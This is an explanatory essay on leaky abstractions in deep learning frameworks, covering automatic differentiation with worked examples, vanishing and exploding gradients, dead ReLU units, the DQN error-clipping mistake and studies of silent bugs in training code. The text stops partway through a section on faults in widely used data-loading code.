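# Leaky abstractions in deep learning frameworks as a precedent for AI-written research code

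## What frameworks hide: abstraction, gradients and automatic differentiation

A deep learning framework, such as TensorFlow or PyTorch, is a software library that supplies the components of neural networks and performs automatic differentiation, which computes the gradients used to adjust a network during training. Before frameworks, a researcher who invented a new kind of network usually had to derive the gradient formulas on paper and then program them. Frameworks automated this work, so researchers could stop looking at it. Some then met training failures they could not explain, and a few concluded that everyone in the field should learn backpropagation, the method that frameworks had automated. The episode is relevant again because researchers can now delegate the whole program for an experiment, rather than only the gradient calculation, to coding agents, which are AI systems that write,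 run and revise code in response to requests in ordinary language.

### Abstractions and their leaks

In computing, an abstraction is an interface that lets someone use a mechanism without knowing how it works inside. In a file system, for example, the user sees folders and files, while the disk holds only bits at certain locations. The programmer Joel Spolsky argued in his 2002 essay *The Law of Leaky Abstractions* that such interfaces never hide everything. His main example is the pair of protocols beneath web pages and email.

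The lower protocol, IP, sends data in packets that can vanish, arrive out of order or arrive garbled. The upper protocol, TCP, uses IP to build a connection that looks reliable by checking what has arrived, resending what is missing and putting the pieces back in order. A program that uses TCP receives a clean stream of data. But if someone cuts the cable, resending doesn't help. And if the computer is on an overloaded hub (a device that joins several computers to one network), only some of the packets get through, so TCP still works, but very slowly. The programmer, who had every reason to forget about IP, now has a problem that originates there.

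This is a leaky abstraction, one whose hidden workings sometimes affect users, who must then understand them to fix the problem. Spolsky's law reads "All non-trivial abstractions, to some degree, are leaky." Another of his examples is SQL, in which a programmer describes the data wanted from a database and the database decides how to find it. Two queries with the same meaning can differ in speed by a factor of thousands, and a programmer who wants to know why has to study how the database runs them. Spolsky concluded that abstractions "save us time working, but they don't save us time learning", and he applied this to tools that generate code as well.

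Spolsky argues for this law from examples, and the qualifiers "non-trivial" and "to some degree" leave hardly any room for a counterexample. The law also doesn't specify how often abstractions leak. Many people send email for decades without learning what a packet is, and they lose little by it. So the law alone can't settle whether users of a particular abstraction should study its internals. That depends on how often it leaks, how much harm a leak does, and whether users notice the leak, which is easy when a connection dies.

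### Parameters, loss and gradient

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. *TensorFlow* (Abadi, Barham and colleagues, 2016), a paper on Google's framework, mentions an image classifier with 2.3 million parameters and language models with about a billion. Training means finding parameter values that make the network do its task well. To do this, the researcher defines a loss, a single number that measures how wrong the network's outputs are on the training examples.

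The gradient of the loss is the list of numbers that gives, for each parameter, how much the loss would change if that parameter changed slightly. A positive entry means that raising the parameter makes the loss worse. Gradient descent, the basic training method, moves every parameter a little way against its own entry in the list:

$$w' = w - \alpha \, \frac{\partial L}{\partial w}$$

Here $L$ is the loss, $w$ is one parameter, and $\alpha$ is the learning rate, a small positive number that the researcher chooses. Training repeats this update many times, usually on a new small set of examples each time.

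### One neuron by hand

The smallest useful case is one neuron with one input. The neuron multiplies its input $x$ by a weight $w$, adds a bias $b$, and passes the sum $z$ through the sigmoid function $s(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. In this example, $x = 1$, $w = 2$, $b = 0$, the target output $t$ is 0, and the loss is half the squared error. (LibreTexts' *The cross entropy cost function* uses the same task, turning an input of 1 into an output of 0, with different starting values.)

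The forward calculation runs from input to loss. Each step has a local derivative, which measures how the step's output changes with its input.

| Step | Result | Local derivative | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| $z = wx + b$ | 2 | $\partial z/\partial w = x$ | 1 |
| $a = s(z)$ | 0.881 | $da/dz = a(1-a)$ | 0.105 |
| $L = \frac{1}{2}(a-t)^2$ | 0.388 | $dL/da = a - t$ | 0.881 |

The weight affects the loss only through $z$, and $z$ only through $a$. The chain rule of calculus says that in such a case the derivatives multiply:

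$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w} = \frac{dL}{da}\cdot\frac{da}{dz}\cdot\frac{\partial z}{\partial w} = 0.881 \times 0.105 \times 1 = 0.0925$$

For the bias, the last factor is $\partial z/\partial b = 1$, so its entry in the gradient is 0.0925 too. As a rough check on the weight's entry, raising $w$ from 2 to 2.01 raises the loss from 0.38790 to 0.38882, a slope of about 0.092, which is close to the computed 0.0925.

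With a learning rate of 0.5, one step of gradient descent changes $w$ from 2 to 1.954 and $b$ from 0 to −0.046. The neuron's output moves in the right direction, from 0.881 to 0.871.

Backpropagation is this procedure on a larger scale. It applies the chain rule from the network's output back to its input and keeps the partial products for reuse. In the example, the gradients for the weight and the bias shared the product of the first two factors, so it had to be computed only once. In a network with many layers, this reuse saves nearly all the computation.

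### Recording forwards, replaying backwards

A program can do this bookkeeping. *Automatic Differentiation in Machine Learning* (Baydin, Pearlmutter and colleagues, 2015) lists four ways to compute derivatives. People can derive the formulas by hand, which is slow and error-prone. They can nudge each parameter and measure the change in the loss, as in the check above, but that takes at least one extra run of the network per parameter, so millions of runs for a single update. They can have a computer algebra system manipulate the formula, but the resulting expressions tend to grow until they take far too long to evaluate. The fourth way is automatic differentiation, in which software derives the gradient computation from the program the user wrote for the forward calculation.

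Automatic differentiation relies on the fact that any numerical program can be broken down into a sequence of elementary operations (additions, multiplications, sines, logarithms) whose derivatives are known. Reverse mode, the variant that suits machine learning, has two phases. First the program runs as usual while the software records each operation and keeps the intermediate results. Then the software goes through the record in reverse. It starts at the output with the number 1, the derivative of the output with respect to itself, and multiplies by one local derivative after another until it reaches the inputs.

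When a quantity affects the output by more than one route, its derivative is the sum of the contributions from each route. Baydin and colleagues use the function $y = \ln x_1 + x_1 x_2 - \sin x_2$ at $x_1 = 2$, $x_2 = 5$. Here $x_2$ affects $y$ through both the product and the sine. The product contributes 2 and the sine contributes $-\cos 5$, or about −0.284, so the derivative is about 1.716. One reverse pass computes both this derivative and the one for $x_1$, which is 5.5.

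Reverse mode is attractive because it needs only that single pass. According to Baydin and colleagues, computing a gradient this way usually takes two to three times as much computation as running the function itself, no matter how many inputs the function has. In their timings on a physics formula with 50 variables, reverse mode took about twice as long as the formula, and nudging took nearly 29 times as long as the formula. Neural networks suit reverse mode almost ideally because they have millions of inputs in this sense (the parameters) and one output (the loss). *Automatic differentiation in ML* (2018) uses "backpropagation" as the name for reverse mode when it is applied in machine learning.

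The replay takes extra memory because the intermediate results have to stay available until it reaches them. This is already a small leak in the abstraction. An earlier white paper on Google's framework, also titled *TensorFlow* (2016), notes that the replay uses the earliest results last, and that users have less control over memory when the software adds the gradient steps for them.

### What the user writes

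In PyTorch the one-neuron example looks like this:

```python
import torch

x = torch.tensor(1.0)
w = torch.tensor(2.0, requires_grad=True)
b = torch.tensor(0.0, requires_grad=True)

a = torch.sigmoid(w * x + b)     # 0.881
loss = 0.5 * (a - 0.0) ** 2      # 0.388

loss.backward()
print(w.grad, b.grad)            # tensor(0.0925) tensor(0.0925)
```

The user writes the forward calculation and `loss.backward()`, but no derivatives. The flag `requires_grad=True` marks the numbers for which the user wants a gradient, and PyTorch records every operation that involves them. Here it records six: a multiplication, an addition, the sigmoid, a subtraction, a squaring and a halving. It also stores the values it will need to compute the gradients, such as the number that was squared. The call to `backward()` then goes through the six operations in reverse and puts the results in `w.grad` and `b.grad`.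 The factor $a(1-a)$, which made the gradient much smaller, is computed inside the library and never appears in the user's code.

The difference in labour is clearer with a slightly larger network. In the university course notes *Backpropagation & Automatic Differentiation*, Rudzicz trains a network with eight hidden neurons to separate two crescents of points, first with a hand-written gradient and then with PyTorch. The hand-written version needs seven lines of derivatives, each with array dimensions to get right, while the PyTorch version needs one call. Both networks classify 82 of 100 held-out points correctly, the first after 150 passes through the data and the second after 80.

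### How researchers stopped deriving gradients

Reverse-mode automatic differentiation is older than deep learning frameworks. Baydin and colleagues note that people often credit Linnainmaa with the first published description, in 1970, and Speelpenning with the first truly automatic implementation, in 1980. Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams popularized backpropagation in 1986. Yet machine learning researchers kept deriving gradients by hand for each new model, and as late as 2014 Baydin and Pearlmutter complained in *Automatic Differentiation of Algorithms for Machine Learning* that practitioners made little use of the available tools. Deriving gradients by hand took effort, and, as Rudzicz points out, formulas hard-coded for one network no longer match it once somebody adds a layer.

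Theano, a Python library from a laboratory at the University of Montreal, had been in development since 2008. Its user wrote a mathematical expression for the loss, and the library worked back through it to construct an expression for the gradient (Al-Rfou, Alain and colleagues, 2016, *Theano*). Development ended in 2017, according to *Unveiling the frontiers of deep learning* (2023). By then Google had released TensorFlow, which worked similarly and could spread the computation over many machines. Abadi and colleagues explain that the user composes layers and a loss function, and the library derives the backpropagation. Users could also try out new update rules in ordinary code. In Google's previous system, even a modest change to an update rule had meant rewriting part of the C++ core, which most users could not do.

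Both libraries required users to describe the computation first and run it afterwards, which made mistakes hard to trace. PyTorch dropped this requirement and makes a new record of the computation each time the program runs, so a model is an ordinary Python program, and print statements and debuggers work on it. Paszke, Lerer and colleagues (2019), in *PyTorch*, counted 296 submissions to the ICLR 2019 conference that mentioned the library. They wanted the library to handle the complexity of machine learning and keep it "hidden behind intuitive APIs free of side-effects and unexpected performance cliffs" (an API is the set of commands through which a program uses a library). A researcher can stop a PyTorch program and look at every forward value, but the derivative formulas for most built-in functions stay in the C++ core. The basic mechanism has not changed since. Red Hat (2026) still describes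 a record of the forward pass and a chain-rule pass back through it.

*SO(8) Supergravity and the Magic of Machine Learning* (2019), a physics paper, reports that with automatic differentiation the researchers had to write code only for the loss. It also became almost trivial to explore ideas that needed gradients of quantities built from other gradients. Nobody would have tried many of these ideas if each had first required several days of algebra.

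### What the framework promises

A framework is meant to return only the derivative of the program as the user wrote it, along the path the program took when it ran, to the accuracy of the computer's arithmetic. PyTorch's *Autograd mechanics* summarizes this as "what you run is what you differentiate".

A program may not compute what the user intended. Suppose the user of the one-neuron example types a target of 1 by mistake. The gradient for $w$ is −0.0125, which is correct for the mistaken loss, so training pushes the weight up when it should go down. No error message appears, because the differentiation itself is correct.

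Automatic differentiation is strictly valid only when every elementary operation has a derivative at the point in question, and some popular operations do not. ReLU, a function that leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into 0, has a corner at exactly 0, where its slope could equally be taken as 0 or 1. PyTorch returns 0 there, as a developer confirms in the forum thread *What is the gradient of relu(x) = max(0, x)*. The gradient of the square root at 0 can be infinite. The logarithm of a negative number doesn't exist, and according to PyTorch's note, its gradient is arbitrary and an error message is possible but not guaranteed. However, if a program overwrites a stored value that the replay needs, PyTorch reliably detects the change and stops with an error.

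Automatic differentiation doesn't guarantee that a model will learn. A gradient gives the slope at one point, and the user still chooses the step size, starting values, functions and loss. Rudzicz tells students that, even with automatic differentiation, they still have to do the modelling, sanity checks and evaluation. A note by PyTorch's developers calls knowledge of the machinery "not strictly necessary" but recommends it, partly because it helps with debugging.

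## How a correctly computed gradient can still stop a network from learning

In gradient descent, a gradient entry close to 0 barely changes its parameter, even when the network's output is badly wrong, and a very large entry can move the parameter far from any useful value. Either can happen when the framework computes the derivative correctly. The derivative describes how the loss responds to a tiny change in a parameter, which can be a poor guide to how far the parameter has to move.

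### Saturated sigmoids

Take the one-neuron example again, with input 1, bias 0, target 0 and half the squared error as the loss, but start the weight at 10 instead of 2. Nothing else in the user's program changes. The sum $z$ is now 10 and the output is 0.99995, about as wrong as a sigmoid can be when the target is 0. The loss is 0.500, up from 0.388. One might expect a stronger correction, but the gradient is

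$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w} = (a-t)\cdot a(1-a)\cdot x = 0.99995 \times 0.0000454 \times 1 = 0.0000454$$

This is about 2,000 times smaller than the 0.0925 at a weight of 2.

The cause is the middle factor, $a(1-a)$, which is the derivative of the sigmoid. It peaks at 0.25 when the output is 0.5 and falls towards 0 as the output approaches 0 or 1. A neuron is called saturated when its output is close to 0 or 1. The sigmoid is almost flat there, so a small change in the weight really does make almost no difference to the loss.

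With a learning rate of 0.5, the neuron needs about 22,000 updates to bring its sum from 10 down to 2, where the earlier example started. With a weight of 20, the output rounds to exactly 1 in the 32-bit arithmetic that frameworks use by default, so the factor $1-a$ is exactly 0 and the weight never changes. Lecture slides from the University of British Columbia describe the same problem, in which the computer sets tiny gradients to 0 and training stops.

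Depth makes the problem worse even for neurons that are not saturated. As the gradient passes back through a network, each layer multiplies it by a sigmoid derivative and by the weights. If the weights are around 1, each layer multiplies the gradient by at most 0.25, and ten layers multiply it by at most $0.25^{10}$, or about one millionth. A weight of 4 would cancel the 0.25, but large weights also tend to push the sums away from 0, where the derivative is smaller. The layers closest to the input receive the smallest gradients. According to a Google course page, which lists this among the common ways for backpropagation to go wrong, those layers train very slowly or not at all.

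The user saw a program that ran normally and a loss that hardly fell. A flat loss can have many causes, such as a learning rate that is too low, data that don't contain the answer, or a network that has already learned what it can. The factor responsible, $a(1-a)$, was hidden in the library's code.

There are several remedies. Small starting weights keep the sums near 0, and later framework defaults took care of much of this. For the output neuron, the user can change the loss. The cross-entropy loss for a target of 0 or 1 is

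$$L = -\left[\,t \ln a + (1-t)\ln(1-a)\,\right], \qquad \frac{dL}{da} = \frac{a-t}{a(1-a)}$$

The derivative of the cross-entropy loss has $a(1-a)$ in its denominator, which cancels the sigmoid's derivative and leaves only $a-t$. At a weight of 10, the gradient is then 0.99995, about 22,000 times larger than with the squared error. The cancellation works only for the last neuron, and every hidden sigmoid still multiplies the gradient by its own small derivative. Researchers largely replaced the sigmoid in hidden layers with ReLU, whose derivative is exactly 1 for positive inputs, so the activation derivatives don't shrink the gradient however many active layers it passes through.

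### Dead ReLU units

ReLU has a flat stretch of its own, and this one is perfectly flat. A ReLU unit (a neuron that uses ReLU) computes $z = w \cdot x + b$ and outputs $a = \max(0, z)$. For a single training example, the gradient for the weight on input $x_i$ is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_i} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial a}\cdot r(z)\cdot x_i, \qquad r(z) = \begin{cases}1 & z > 0\\ 0 & z < 0\end{cases}$$

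The formula for the bias is the same without $x_i$. The gradient for a set of examples is the average of these terms. If $z$ is negative on every example, $r(z)$ is 0 in every term, so the average is 0 no matter how large $\partial L/\partial a$ is. The update then leaves the weights and bias unchanged. If the inputs also stay the same, $z$ is negative again on the next pass, and plain gradient descent can't get the unit out of this state. *Maxwell's Demon at Work* (2024) calls a unit inactive if it outputs 0 on the entire training set, and dead if it becomes inactive during training and remains so.

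A single large step can kill a unit. Suppose a unit has one input, a weight of 1 and a bias of 0, and the loss is again half the squared error. On an example with input 3 and target 3, the output is correct. On a second example, with input 1 and target 0, the output is 1, so the gradient is 1 for both the weight and the bias. With a learning rate of 0.1, updating on the second example changes the weight to 0.9 and the bias to −0.1, and the output on that example falls from 1 to 0.8. With a learning rate of 1, the update changes the weight to 0 and the bias to −1, so $z$ is −1 for every input. The unit then outputs 0 on the first example, where the loss is now 4.5 but the gradient is 0.

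*Deep Learning Activation Functions* (2024) says that high learning rates and large negative biases make the dying ReLU problem worse. Units can also be dead from the start. *Compelling ReLU Networks to Exhibit Exponentially Many Linear Regions at Initialization* (2023) points out that random starting values can make every unit in a layer negative, which becomes more likely as networks get deeper. Such a layer outputs only zeros. Earlier layers get no gradient, and neither do the next layer's weights, because their inputs are 0. The biases after the dead layer and the weights further on can still change, but no information about the input reaches them, so the network can only learn to give the same answer to every input.

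When a whole layer died, the user could at least notice that the network gave the same output for every input. If only a third of the layer's units died, the loss still went down and the network still worked, though perhaps less well than it should have. The user could find the dead units only by looking at the layer's outputs and counting the zeros.

How often units stay dead is less clear. *Activation Functions in Artificial Neural Networks* (2021) works through a toy network in which an inactive unit becomes active again, and concludes that inactive units are common during training but rarely stay dead for all of it. This is compatible with the derivation above, because a unit in a deep layer gets its inputs from layers that are still learning, so its sum can turn positive even if its own weights have not moved. In *Why ReLU Units Sometimes Die* (2018), Douglas and Yu trained variants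 of two convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, a collection of small labelled images. In layers without skip connections (links that carry a signal past a layer), units were generally active less than half the time at the end of training, and tended to be less active closer to the output. Their mathematical analysis of a single unit suggests that dying units may learn more slowly, whatever the starting weights. So the practical damage is often wasted capacity and slower training, and in extreme cases complete failure.

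Users can lower the learning rate or switch to a variant such as LeakyReLU, as Google's *Neural Networks* still recommends. LeakyReLU multiplies negative inputs by a small number, such as 0.01, instead of replacing them with 0. In the example above, the dead unit would output −0.01 for the input 3, and the gradient for its weight would be −0.09. This small gradient pushes the weight up, so the unit can recover. The scale of the targets also matters, though few people would suspect it when they see a poor result. *The effect of Target Normalization and Momentum on Dying ReLU* (2020) cites earlier experiments that linked small reward scales in reinforcement learning to a higher risk of dying units.

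### Exploding and vanishing gradients in recurrent networks

A recurrent neural network reads a sequence one item at a time and uses the same weights to update an internal state after each item. In a framework, the user writes this as a loop. The backward pass goes through the loop in reverse and multiplies by the local derivatives of each step.

In a simplified recurrent network with no inputs and a single number $x$ as its state, each step multiplies the state by a weight $w$. After 100 steps the state is $w^{100}$ times its starting value $x_0$, and the derivative of the last state with respect to the first is also $w^{100}$, which is about 13,800 for a weight of 1.1 and 0.000027 for a weight of 0.9. The derivative with respect to the weight after $t$ steps is $t\,x_0\,w^{t-1}$. With $x_0 = 1$ and 100 steps, this is about 1.25 million for the weight of 1.1 and 0.003 for the weight of 0.9,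 so no single learning rate suits both.

*On the difficulty of training Recurrent Neural Networks* (Pascanu, Mikolov and Bengio, 2012) works out the general case, in which the state is a list of numbers and the weights form a matrix. The result depends on the size of the matrix's largest eigenvalue, the largest factor by which the matrix stretches a vector without turning it. In a network without activation functions, the contributions of distant steps vanish if this size is below 1 and can explode only if it is above 1. An activation function changes the threshold to 1 divided by the function's largest slope. The sigmoid's largest slope is 0.25, so its threshold is 4. Tanh, a similar function with outputs between −1 and 1, has a largest slope of 1, so its threshold is 1.

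An exploding gradient is hard to overlook because training goes well until the loss suddenly jumps or the numbers overflow. Pascanu and colleagues explain the jump with a plot of the loss for a network with one hidden unit that must reach a certain value after 50 time steps. The surface is a gentle valley that ends in a steep wall. Near the wall the gradient is very large, so the next update throws the parameters back across the valley and may undo the progress of many earlier updates. The gradient at the wall is correct, but it describes the loss accurately only over a distance much shorter than the update.

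A vanishing gradient is harder to recognize than an exploding one, because the network still learns relations between neighbouring items and only misses those between distant ones. *Natural Language Understanding with Distributed Representation* (2015), a set of lecture notes, explains that a researcher can detect an explosion just by checking the norm (the overall length) of the gradient. But if the gradient for a distant item is close to 0, the researcher can't tell whether the data contains no relation between the two items or the network has badly chosen parameters.

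The remedy for explosions is gradient clipping. The user sets a threshold $c$, and if the norm of the gradient $g$ reaches it, the program shortens the gradient to that length:

$$g \leftarrow \frac{c}{\lVert g \rVert}\, g \quad \text{if } \lVert g \rVert \ge c$$

Norm clipping with a threshold of 5 scales a gradient of (30, 40), whose norm is 50, down to (3, 4), which has the same direction. An earlier version by Mikolov limits each entry separately, which would turn the same gradient into (5, 5) and change its direction, but Pascanu and colleagues found that the two versions behave similarly in practice. They suggest basing the threshold on the average norm over many updates, and report that results were not very sensitive to it. Clipping reduced the test error from 1.50 to 1.42 bits per character on a task of predicting the next character in a text, and reduced the training error from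 8.25 to 6.54 on one of three music collections. Training and test errors mostly fell together, so Pascanu and colleagues conclude that clipping helps the optimization itself.

Clipping can't help with vanishing gradients, because it only shortens gradients that are too long. Pascanu and colleagues tested it on a task where a long stream of symbols contains two special ones, each an A or a B, and the network must report them in order at the end. Beyond 20 symbols, neither plain gradient descent nor gradient descent with clipping solved the task. They then added a term to the loss that penalizes shrinking or growth of the backward signal between steps. With clipping and this penalty together, the network succeeded every time on sequences of up to 200 symbols. On the hardest of their other artificial tasks, however, only one attempt in eight succeeded. An older remedy, the LSTM, changes the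 network itself. It contains units that feed their value back to themselves with a fixed weight of 1, so the signal passing back through that connection doesn't shrink, even over 100 steps.

### Error clipping in DQN

Another kind of clipping caused a failure that the user introduced by hand. DQN is a deep reinforcement learning method from DeepMind that learned to play Atari video games from the images on the screen. Its network takes in the current situation and gives one number for each possible action, the Q-value, an estimate of the total reward that will follow. For training, the program computes a target from what happened next:

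$$y = r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a')$$

Here $r$ is the reward received, $s'$ is the next situation, and $\gamma$ is a number slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The error $e$ is the difference between the Q-value of the chosen action and this target. An older copy of the network computes the target, which the program treats as fixed.

The 2015 paper on DQN recommends to "clip the error term from the update [...] to be between -1 and 1". OpenAI (2017), in a post that released its own version of DQN, pointed out that this sentence has two readings. A programmer can clip the error and then compute the loss from it, so that the loss is $\frac{1}{2}\,\text{clip}(e)^2$. Or the programmer can leave the loss alone and clip the error where it appears as a factor in the gradient. OpenAI found clipping inside the loss the more natural reading, but it is the wrong one. Clipping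 the factor in the gradient is correct, and it amounts to using the Huber loss:

$$L(e) = \begin{cases}\frac{1}{2}e^2 & |e| \le 1\\ |e| - \frac{1}{2} & |e| > 1\end{cases}$$

The Huber loss is quadratic near 0 and linear further out, so its slope never exceeds 1. The table gives the gradient with respect to the Q-value for errors of different sizes.

| Error | Squared error | Clipping inside the loss | Huber loss |
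|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 30 | 30 | 0 | 1 |

In PyTorch, the difference for an error of 3 looks like this:

```python
import torch
import torch.nn.functional as F

target = torch.tensor(0.0)
q = torch.tensor(3.0, requires_grad=True)

wrong = 0.5 * (q - target).clamp(-1, 1) ** 2    # 0.5
print(torch.autograd.grad(wrong, q))            # (tensor(0.),)

right = F.huber_loss(q, target)                 # 2.5
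print(torch.autograd.grad(right, q))            # (tensor(1.),)
```

The function `clamp` returns 1 for every error above 1, so the loss is constant there, its derivative is 0, and the network learns nothing from the experiences it gets most wrong. Small errors still produce the right gradients, so the agent's scores improve, but they end up lower than they should. The faulty version also caps the loss at 0.5 per example. For the error of 3 above, it gives a loss of 0.5 instead of 2.5, so a user who compared the two loss curves might well prefer the faulty one.

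DeepMind's released program, *DQN 3.0*, helps to explain the paper's wording. It has no loss function. The code computes the error, clips it to the allowed range, and passes it to the backward pass as the gradient at the network's output for the chosen action. The "error term from the update" is therefore a variable in the code that can be clipped directly. Automatic differentiation starts from a loss, so a user who wants to reproduce the method in a framework has to find a loss whose derivative is the clipped error. That requires knowing what the backward pass will do with that loss.

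A user in the PyTorch forum thread *Creating a Clipped Loss Function* made this mistake while trying to follow the DQN paper. The user's code computed the squared errors, clamped them and squared the result. It ran without an error message, which the user took as a sign that the backward pass was working correctly. Another user replied with a three-line calculation showing that the gradient becomes 0 as soon as the clamp takes effect. The code also squares the error twice, so even errors below 1 produce the wrong updates. A later reply recommended clamping each parameter's gradient after the backward pass, as the official PyTorch tutorial did. This avoids the zero gradients but differs from DeepMind's code, which clips the error. If the error is 30 and the Q-value has derivatives of 0.01 and 2 with respect to two parameters, clipping the error gives gradients of 0.01 and 2, while clipping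 the parameters' gradients gives 0.3 and 1.

OpenAI reports the clipping mistake for one DQN implementation. It also looked at ten popular reimplementations of reinforcement learning algorithms and found that six had subtle bugs that a community member had discovered and the author had confirmed. Some programs ignored the gradients on some examples, and others reported scores higher than the true ones. The sample is small, and OpenAI doesn't explain how it chose the programs. Still, the programs were popular, and the count includes only bugs that somebody had already found. To catch the clipping mistake, OpenAI advises printing the gradients and checking that they look as expected, which takes a few lines in TensorFlow.

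Later work made the Huber loss a less obvious choice. *Revisiting Rainbow* (2020) compared it with squared error in DQN, and squared error did much better on a group of small test environments. On the 60 Atari games, the result depended on the optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into updates. The Huber loss tended to do better with RMSProp, which may explain the original choice. Patterson, Liao and White (2022), in *Robust Losses for Learning Value Functions*, note that clipping errors in this kind of learning resembles the Huber loss but doesn't minimize any known loss, because the updates ignore the target's dependence on the network. Neither result supports putting the clip inside the loss, which discards the large errors. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), modern implementations usually use the Huber loss.

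### Right derivatives of poor programs, and wrong derivatives

The nudging check from the one-neuron example confirms each of these gradients. Raising the Q-value from 3 to 3.01 leaves the clipped loss at 0.5, so the slope is 0, as PyTorch returned. Raising the saturated neuron's weight from 10 to 10.01 increases the loss by about 0.00000045, which matches the gradient of 0.000045. The differentiation was correct, and the fix in each case was to change something else, such as the activation function, the starting weights, the step or the loss.

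The nudging test does catch a wrong derivative. Programmers can still write derivative rules themselves, as DeepMind did for ReLU in *DQN 3.0*, where one line multiplies the incoming gradient by the sign of the unit's output. The output is never negative, so the factor is 1 or 0, as it should be. If the line had used the sign of the input instead, it would have reversed the gradient's sign for every negative input. The program would have run without an error message, but the nudging test would have exposed the mistake.

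ReLU has a corner at 0, so any slope from 0 to 1 is defensible there. The frameworks PyTorch, TensorFlow and JAX all use 0. A user can get a different slope by writing the same function another way. The expression `x + relu(-x)` equals `relu(x)` for every number, but its gradient at 0 in PyTorch is 1, because PyTorch differentiates the expression as written.

In exact arithmetic this choice would almost never matter, since a sum would practically never be exactly 0. Bertoin, Gerchinovitz and colleagues (2021), in *Numerical influence of ReLU'(0) on backpropagation*, tested this on a computer by training two copies of a network on handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. They gave both copies the same starting weights and the same order of examples, but set the slope at 0 to 0 in one copy and to 1 in the other. The copies stayed identical until update 65, when one sum in the first hidden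 layer came out as exactly 0, and then they diverged. The divergence disappeared with 64-bit numbers, so the cause was rounding, which in 32 bits turns very small sums into exact zeros.

Such events are rare for any given batch of examples. In a test with 1,000 random settings of the weights, using 32-bit arithmetic, the two choices gave different gradients on at least one batch for 40% of the settings, but on only 0.0002% of all combinations of settings and batches. When the gradients differed, the difference was typically about 25 times as large as the gradient itself. In full training runs on small colour images, Bertoin and colleagues found that slopes further than about 0.1 from 0 reduced the accuracy of one standard network, and that 0 was the best choice. Batch normalization, a layer that rescales the signals inside a network, removed the effect in that network but only partly removed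 it in a more sensitive one. On this evidence, framework developers chose a good default for this arbitrary number, and users who never learn of it lose little.

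## Silent failures in deep learning code and the checks that find them

Besides calculating gradients, a training program loads and alters the data, pairs each example with its label, assembles the loss, applies the updates, saves the model and measures its accuracy. A mistake in any of these other steps can cause a silent failure, in which the program runs to the end without an error message and reports plausible results that are wrong or worse than they should be. The user may therefore never look for the mistake.

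### Karpathy's two observations

In April 2019 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy published *A Recipe for Training Neural Networks*, which begins by observing that neural network training is a leaky abstraction. Libraries advertise short snippets that seem to solve any data problem, and programmers are used to software that does work this way. For example, users of Requests, a Python library for fetching web pages, can ignore query strings and connections. Karpathy thought neural networks stop being this simple to use as soon as the task differs slightly from training a standard image classifier, and that people who use them without understanding them are likely to fail.

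His other observation is that training fails silently. If a programmer passes a number to a function that expects text, the program usually stops with an error. But a training program can run without an error even if it combines working parts wrongly. Karpathy gives the example of mirror images, which programmers often add to a set of training pictures for variety. If the label depends on direction, as when the task is to tell left turns from right turns, the label has to change too. A programmer who forgets this gives the network a wrong label for every mirrored picture. The network can still work "pretty well", Karpathy wrote, because it can learn to recognize mirrored pictures and reverse its answer for them. Its accuracy is probably a little lower than it could have been, but the programmer has no correct version to compare it with.

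Karpathy also mentions a text model that receives the item it is supposed to predict as input because of an off-by-one error. Another of his examples is clipping the loss instead of the gradients, as one DQN implementation did.

The two observations describe a worse situation than Spolsky's cut cable, because a programmer whose model loses one percent in accuracy has no reason to look for a cause. Much of Karpathy's advice is therefore about procedure. He adds complexity one piece at a time, predicts what each change will do, and investigates any result that differs from his prediction.

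### How often bugs are silent

Karpathy wrote from experience and gave no counts, but researchers had already begun to collect deep learning bugs. Gwardys (2026) notes in *torchtest2* that studies by Zhang and colleagues (2018), Islam and colleagues (2019) and Humbatova and colleagues (2020) consistently find that a large share of faults don't crash the program. In *Taxonomy of Real Faults in Deep Learning Systems* (2019), Humbatova and colleagues presented a classification for the field to share. According to *Real Faults in Deep Learning Fault Benchmarks* (2024), they analysed 1,059 Stack Overflow posts and GitHub issues by hand, interviewed 20 developers, and checked the classification in a survey of 21 others. It has 92 types of fault in five groups, which include faults in the model's layers, its inputs, the training procedure and the use of the GPU.

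Frameworks have silent bugs too. In *Silent Bugs in Deep Learning Frameworks* (2021), Tambon and colleagues gathered 1,168 closed issues about Keras, TensorFlow's high-level interface, and found 77 reproducible silent bugs that affected users' programs, about 7% of the issues. Chen and colleagues (2023) studied 1,000 fixed bugs in four frameworks, and 24.3% of these gave incorrect results without a crash, according to *Plumbline* (Wen, Wang and colleagues, 2026). The two percentages aren't comparable, because Tambon and colleagues counted only bugs they could reproduce, while Chen and colleagues started from bugs that developers had already fixed.

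Jiang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Training with Confidence*, studied only silent errors. They collected 88 with known causes, 70 from GitHub issues, 16 from forums and 2 from industrial reports.

| Location of the cause | Share of the 88 errors |
|---|---|
| User code | 32% |
| Framework | 32% |
| Mathematical operations | 12% |
| Hardware | 12% |
| Compiler | 8% |
| Other | 4% |

Jiang and colleagues kept only well-documented cases with a clear diagnosis, and most came from library issue trackers. Framework bugs are therefore probably overrepresented, since someone who finds a mistake in their own script has little reason to report it.

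Gwardys examined 28 PyTorch bugs from Stack Overflow that other researchers had reproduced. Thirteen raised an error, six turned out to be questions rather than bugs, and nine were silent. Six of the nine silent bugs had nothing to do with the network itself. One program shuffled the inputs and the labels separately. Another compared predictions and labels in arrays of mismatched shapes. Given a column of 100 predictions and a row of 100 labels, PyTorch raises no error and compares all 10,000 combinations, so the average of those comparisons is not the accuracy.

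These samples include only bugs that somebody noticed, so they can't show how many silent bugs remain in use. Three faults in code that many people ran for a long time give some idea.

### Three faults in widely used code

**Repeated random numbers.** PyTorch users often load data with several worker processes, which may also alter the images at random, for example by cropping them. On Linux, each worker traditionally started as a copy of the main program, including the state of the random number generator in NumPy, the usual Python library for arrays. All workers then drew the same "random" numbers, so with eight workers, eight consecutive batches got the same crops. By default, PyTorch also started new workers for every pass through the data, so the same numbers could come up again in each pass. PyTorch's own generator did not have this problem, because PyTorch gave each worker a different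 seed.

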